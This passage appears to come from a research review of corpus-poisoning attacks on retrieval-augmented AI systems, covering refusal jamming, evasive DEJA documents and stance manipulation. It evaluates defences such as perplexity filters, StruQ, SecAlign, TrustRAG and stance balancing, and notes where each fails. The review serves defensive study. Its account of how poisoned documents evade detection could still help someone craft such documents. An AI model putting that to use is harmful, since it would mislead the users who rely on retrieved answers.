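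Soft failures are harder still to identify. About a third of the Pravda citations in Alyukov and colleagues' study appeared in answers that presented the network's claims as part of a set of "conflicting reports". These answers resemble the evasive ones that DEJA produces with invented disagreements, because they leave the reader unsure about a false claim. But the Pravda pages were promoting a claim, so the hedging may be a side effect of a failed attempt to plant it, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone wanted the chatbot to be vague.

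To confirm jamming, an investigator would need to show that the system answers a question when a particular document is absent and stops answering when it is present. They would have to repeat both tests, because answers vary from run to run. They would also have to put a harmless document in the suspect one's place, to check that the system didn't refuse simply because a useful document had been displaced from the prompt. They would need separate evidence of intent. An operator with saved prompts and control of the index could run these tests, but an outsider usually sees only the refusal.

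## Which defences work against which goal?

Each defence checks for a particular sign of poisoning, such as odd text, a planted command, a passage that doesn't fit with the others or a one-sided set of arguments, and few attacks show all of these signs. The blockers that Shafran and colleagues built by search are gibberish, DEJA's documents are fluent but evasive, and stance poisoning can use documents with no errors. A filter that stops one of these attacks may therefore not stop another.

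### Filtering out odd text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/16, the perplexity would be 16, as if the model had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has a high perplexity because the next token is hard to predict.

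Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to calculate the perplexity of about 680 search-built blockers and 250 genuine passages. The blockers averaged 290.64 and the genuine passages 15.93. The AUC measures how well a filter could separate the two groups. Here it is the chance that a random blocker has a higher perplexity than a random genuine passage, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The blockers' AUC was about 0.95, although the paper gives it as 0.05, apparently because it makes the comparison the other way round.

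A perplexity filter catches gibberish, whatever the attacker's goal. Planted instructions and blockers written by a language model also cause refusals, but their perplexity is normal. An attacker could also make the search for poisoned text favour natural wording, and TabooRAG's invented court orders already read like ordinary documents.

DEJA's documents come from a language model too, and the filter fails against them. Zhang and colleagues compared them with genuine passages from three datasets:

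| Dataset | Average perplexity, genuine | Average perplexity, DEJA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On HotpotQA, the filter helps somewhat, but a threshold strict enough to catch most of the planted documents would also remove many genuine ones. On FiQA, the planted document was more predictable than the genuine one about four times out of five. An operator could reverse the filter to remove unusually predictable text, but would then lose some of the clearest financial pages.

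FlippedRAG reports a similar pattern for attacks that change an answer's stance. PoisonedRAG's one-sided texts had unusually low perplexity, probably because a language model wrote them. FlippedRAG's attack adds only a short sentence to an existing document, and the altered documents looked normal on this measure.

A spam detector of the kind search engines use, which looks for overused terms, worked better. At one threshold, it flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents, 25% of FlippedRAG's and 7% of clean ones. PoisonedRAG copies the question into the document, so the question's keywords made up 18% of the text of its documents, compared with 6% for FlippedRAG and 4% for clean documents. A threshold that catches about half of FlippedRAG's documents also flags 22% of clean ones.

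Blockers and DEJA's documents also begin with a copy of the question, so a spam detector might catch some of them. However, DEJA works nearly as well without the copy, so an attacker could leave it out to avoid this check.

### Rewording the question

A search-built blocker takes its opening from the exact question, and the search tunes the rest of the text to that wording. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo reword each of 50 questions five ways. The blockers still reached the prompt for roughly 60% to 80% of the new versions in nearly every test, but they jammed only 2% to 16%. Rewording therefore seems to work mainly by disrupting the tuned text's effect on the generator, and less by keeping the blocker out of the prompt.

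Rewording questions also changes the answers when there is no attack. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of questions lost their answer when reworded, while 6% to 10% gained one. For four of the six models, rewording lost more answers than the blockers still jammed after rewording. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo reworded a question about the Hindu festival of Holi by translating it into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B replied about Passover. The operator would run the risk of losing an answer on every question, including the great majority that nobody had attacked.

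Rewording the question had little effect on DEJA. Its soft-failure rate fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions, from 98% to 95% on FiQA and from 85% to 84% on HotpotQA. Its retrieval hook covers the subject in general terms, and its claim that the sources disagree applies however the user phrases the question. Rewording had an intermediate effect on attacks that change the answer's stance, as the earlier tests of FlippedRAG showed.

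An operator could reword the documents instead. Rewording cut the blockers' success rate to below 10%, because it turns most of the gibberish into ordinary text. But the operator would have to reword the whole corpus, which is expensive and could introduce errors into genuine documents.

### Retrieving more documents

If an attacker plants one document, retrieving more passages should dilute it. This worked to some extent against blockers but not against DEJA.

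| Passages retrieved | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker, Llama-2-7B | 60% | – | 66% | – | 59% | – | 51% |
| Blocker, Vicuna-7B | 72% | – | 39% | – | 38% | – | 26% |
| DEJA, Llama-2-7B | – | 97% | – | 97% | – | 98% | 99% |
| DEJA, Mistral-7B | – | 86% | – | 87% | – | 90% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues think the models attend more to the planted document than to the passages around it. Alternatively, a longer prompt may make these old models vaguer even without an attack. Measuring answers without an attack at each prompt length would help separate the two explanations.

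Retrieving more passages (a larger k) helps only if the corpus has correct passages and the extra ones retrieved contain the answer. In the poisoning benchmark, adding correct passages to the corpus sharply weakened refusal attacks.

### Teaching the model to ignore planted commands

StruQ and SecAlign defend against prompt injection by separating the operator's instructions from outside data and fine-tuning the model to follow only the instructions. StruQ trains the model to respond correctly when the data contains a command, and SecAlign also trains it away from responses that obey the command.

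Shafran and colleagues tested the StruQ defence on three models and three kinds of refusal, with 20 questions for each combination. On Llama-3-8B, StruQ cut the success rate of planted instructions from 40–65% to 10–15%. It also helped Mistral-7B but not the older Llama-7B, where an instruction to claim a lack of information worked on 60% of questions with StruQ and 45% without it.

StruQ raised the success rate of search-built blockers in eight of the nine settings. Some of these increases were a single question, but the largest, on Mistral, was eight questions, from 25% to 65%. Shafran and colleagues point out that StruQ is weaker against optimised attacks than against simple commands. That explains why StruQ didn't stop the blockers, but not why they succeeded more often with it in place.

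SecAlign was much more effective. With it, search-built blockers succeeded on 5% to 20% of questions, and planted instructions succeeded on at most 10%. However, a model trained to disregard commands in its input may also disregard legitimate ones.

Neither defence should have much effect on a document that contains no command, such as a one-sided article. In DEJA's *Great Outdoors* example, the planted text recommends how to phrase an answer and claims that the records conflict. A model trained with SecAlign might ignore the recommendation but still treat the claim as true.

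### Making the system check its answer

Zhang and colleagues tried three defences that examine the evidence or the answer. Self-RAG uses a model trained to critique what it retrieves and writes. Chain-of-Verification makes the system question its draft and revise it. A citation check tests whether the sources support the answer. Each table cell gives DEJA's soft-failure rate, then its hard-failure rate.

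| Defence | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 82% / 4% |
| Self-RAG | 67% / 9% | 68% / 24% | 60% / 25% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 62% / 1% | 77% / 0% | 57% / 8% |
| Citation check | 86% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 82% / 5% |

Self-RAG seems to reduce soft failures by about a quarter, but many of those answers became refusals. On FiQA, soft failures and refusals together fell only from 95% to 92%. A user who gets a refusal still doesn't get the information, although an operator can spot a refusal more easily. Self-RAG also uses its own version of Llama-2, which may refuse more often even when nobody has poisoned the corpus.

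Chain-of-Verification did best, cutting the combined failure rate by 18 to 28 percentage points, but most answers remained empty. The citation check barely helped because the planted document supports the evasive answer. For example, if a source says that the records conflict, an answer that repeats this has a valid citation.

### Looking for outliers and false claims

Other defences compare the retrieved passages with one another, on the assumption that a poisoned passage will contradict the rest or otherwise differ from them.

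RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage separately and then merges the answers. A planted passage can affect only the answer generated from it, so under some conditions the method can guarantee that a limited number of planted passages won't change the result. It requires several extra calls to the language model for every question.

TrustRAG clusters passages by embedding and looks for any that fall outside the main groups. It also compares the passages' wording and has the model resolve conflicts between the passages and what it learned in training. GRADA links similar passages and ranks well-connected ones above isolated ones, much as Google's PageRank ranked web pages by their links.

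These methods suit an attack such as a lone passage that names the wrong composer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* argues that accurate one-sided documents can pass because they stay on topic and agree with the genuine documents on their side. In its corpus, the median cosine similarity between a planted document and its closest planted match was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the same measure among the genuine ProCon documents. A filter that removed near-duplicates would have caught none of the 588 planted documents but flagged six genuine ones.

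GRADA might even promote a group of planted documents, since they support one another. RobustRAG would produce a genuine answer from each document separately and have no basis for rejecting any of them. If FlippedRAG's documents filled all three places in the prompt, all three answers would favour the attacker's side. These are predictions, because the FlippedRAG paper didn't test these defences against its attack.

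Wu and Saxena's test showed that fact-checking each claim doesn't help when the claims are true. It might work better against DEJA, because DEJA's documents can cite organisations and disputes that don't exist.

### Balancing the two sides

*Factual Yet One-Sided* proposes a defence that considers only which side a document takes, not whether it is true or planted. A classifier with 355 million parameters labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as pro, con or neutral. The system then gives the generator the two best-ranked documents for each side and the best neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the system searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank. It also warns the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and instructs it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides.

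The researchers tested the parts separately at the two highest doses of poison, again with Claude Opus 4.8. The cells show stance scores.

| Planted documents | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five per topic, pro | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Seven per topic, pro | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Five per topic, con | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
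| Seven per topic, con | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the correction comes from balancing. The instruction does little by itself, especially against con documents, because it can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. In the con tests, balancing alone brought the score within 0.005 of +0.043, the system's score before poisoning. An operator who wants to restore the original answers, rather than reach a score of 0, might therefore omit the instruction when defending against con documents.

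Balancing reduced the planted documents from 1.7 to 1.2 per prompt in the pro test and from 1.4 to 1.0 in the con test, and gave the other side two places to answer them. Looking further down the ranking was not enough on its own. When the researchers picked five documents at random from the top 20, the scores at the highest dose were still +0.330 and −0.234.

With both parts of the defence, the score moved closer to 0 at every dose, by 0.106 to 0.350. The evidence is weak at the lowest dose, where there was less shift to correct. With four other generators at the highest dose, the pro scores fell to between +0.045 and +0.063, and for three of them the remaining lean was distinguishable from 0. This may be the models' usual lean, since Claude's clean score was similar, but the researchers have no clean scores for the other four.

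The defence makes no extra calls to a large language model. Classifying 20 documents took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the typical time Claude needed to answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16% of that time, and classifying all 50 documents took nearly four seconds.

This defence depends on the classifier, which labelled 90.5% of the planted documents correctly. Because each prompt has five documents, even a low error rate affects many prompts. At least one document was mislabelled in 30% of the prompts in the pro test and 23% in the con test. In most of these mistakes, the classifier confused pro with con.

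One question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two planted documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them con because of their harsh language. They filled both con places, so the generator received four pro documents, one neutral document and no opposing view. The defence raised the number of planted documents in the prompt from three to four. An attacker who knew about the filter could write in this style on purpose, but the researchers didn't test that.

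In a test without poisoning, GPT-5.4 rated how well the answers covered the arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it. Scores for accuracy and source support hardly changed. Two human raters also preferred the defended answers on average. But the undefended answers came from an earlier run with an unrecorded version of Claude, so a difference between versions could account for some of the gain.

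All of these questions were contested. On a settled question, the same quota could create a false balance, so an operator would need a way to decide when to apply it. The filter might also help DEJA, because a document that says the sources disagree could pass as neutral and take the place reserved for neutral evidence, and the added instruction encourages the model to reflect disagreement.

### When a defence does the attacker's work

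A filter can cause the refusal a jammer wants if it deletes the only passage with the answer. Some defences make the system refuse by design. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieved passages, such as a large gap between retrieval scores. If a detector finds one, the system declines to answer.

When one PoisonedRAG passage was planted per HotpotQA question, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five passages per question, they caught none of 96. A single planted passage that copies the question may stand out because its score is very high, but five such passages can fill the results with similar scores and leave no gap.

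An alarm rate of 59 out of 60 defeats an attacker who wants a wrong answer, but a jammer would count each alarm as a success. They would need only a passage suspicious enough to set off the alarm, not a blocker that works on the generator. Dahal and Xiong tested only planted falsehoods, but the risk follows directly from how the detectors respond.

Their main argument is that attack success rates can make a defence look better or worse than it is. They propose collecting four answers to each question: from clean and poisoned passages, with and without the defence. Researchers can then count the attacks that the defence prevents and the bad answers that it introduces. The net reduction is

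N = prevented − introduced.

A third quantity, H, is the change in bad answers when the passages are clean.

They tested their adapted version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage for each. Without the defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's target. TrustRAG removed the target from 20 of those answers but added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 and N was 0. Checking only the 60 successful attacks would miss the 20 answers where the target was added and suggest that the defence had stopped a third of attacks.

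Comparing poisoned answers with clean ones can also mislead. Without TrustRAG, poisoning raised the number of answers containing the target from 17 to 60, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, the number rose from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. The increase was 12 smaller only because TrustRAG produced 12 more answers containing the target from clean passages.

How researchers identify a bad answer matters just as much. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed. TrustRAG had seemed to prevent a bad answer in 20 cases and introduce one in the other 20, but only 16 of the preventions and six of the introductions were real. In the other 14 apparent introductions, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. When a judge model counted only answers that endorsed the claim, the number fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG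 scored slightly worse than a version of RobustRAG under text matching (46 against 42) but much better under the judge model (7 against 20).

A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions, whereas the instruction in the stance-balancing defence helped a little. Operators therefore can't assume that a warning will be useful or harmless without testing it.

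TrustRAG's effect on ordinary answers is also unclear. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge confirmed 87 answers as correct without the defence and 29 with it. It couldn't decide on 80 answers without the defence and 147 with it. If those answers were vague, the defence was itself causing soft failures. But judging errors may also explain the results, since the judge matched human reviewers on correctness for only 50 of 98 answers. The tests used adapted versions of the defences, so the original systems might perform differently.

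The same four-way comparison would suit the other goals. For jamming, researchers would count refusals and empty responses as bad answers, which would expose defences that block an attack by not answering. For opinion manipulation, they could record movement towards either side, which would show whether a defence restores the clean answer or pushes the system towards the opposite side.

The table sets the defences against the three goals. "Untested" means that none of these experiments covers the combination.

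| Defence | Refusal | Empty answer | Changed stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Catches search-built blockers, misses fluent ones | Unreliable against DEJA | Misses FlippedRAG |
| Spam detector | Untested | Untested | Catches PoisonedRAG, misses most FlippedRAG documents |
| Rewording the question | Cuts search-built blockers to 2–16% | Little effect | Cuts FlippedRAG from 63% to 40% |
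| Retrieving more documents | Some reduction | No reduction | Untested |
| StruQ | Stops many instructions, but search-built blockers improved | Untested | Untested |
| SecAlign | Cuts instructions and search-built blockers to 20% or less | Untested | Untested |
| Self-RAG | Untested | Turns many empty answers into refusals | Untested |
| Chain-of-Verification | Untested | Some reduction, but most answers stay empty | Untested |
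| Citation check | Untested | Little effect | Untested |
| RobustRAG, TrustRAG, GRADA | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stance balancing | Untested | Untested | Moves scores 0.11–0.35 closer to 0 |
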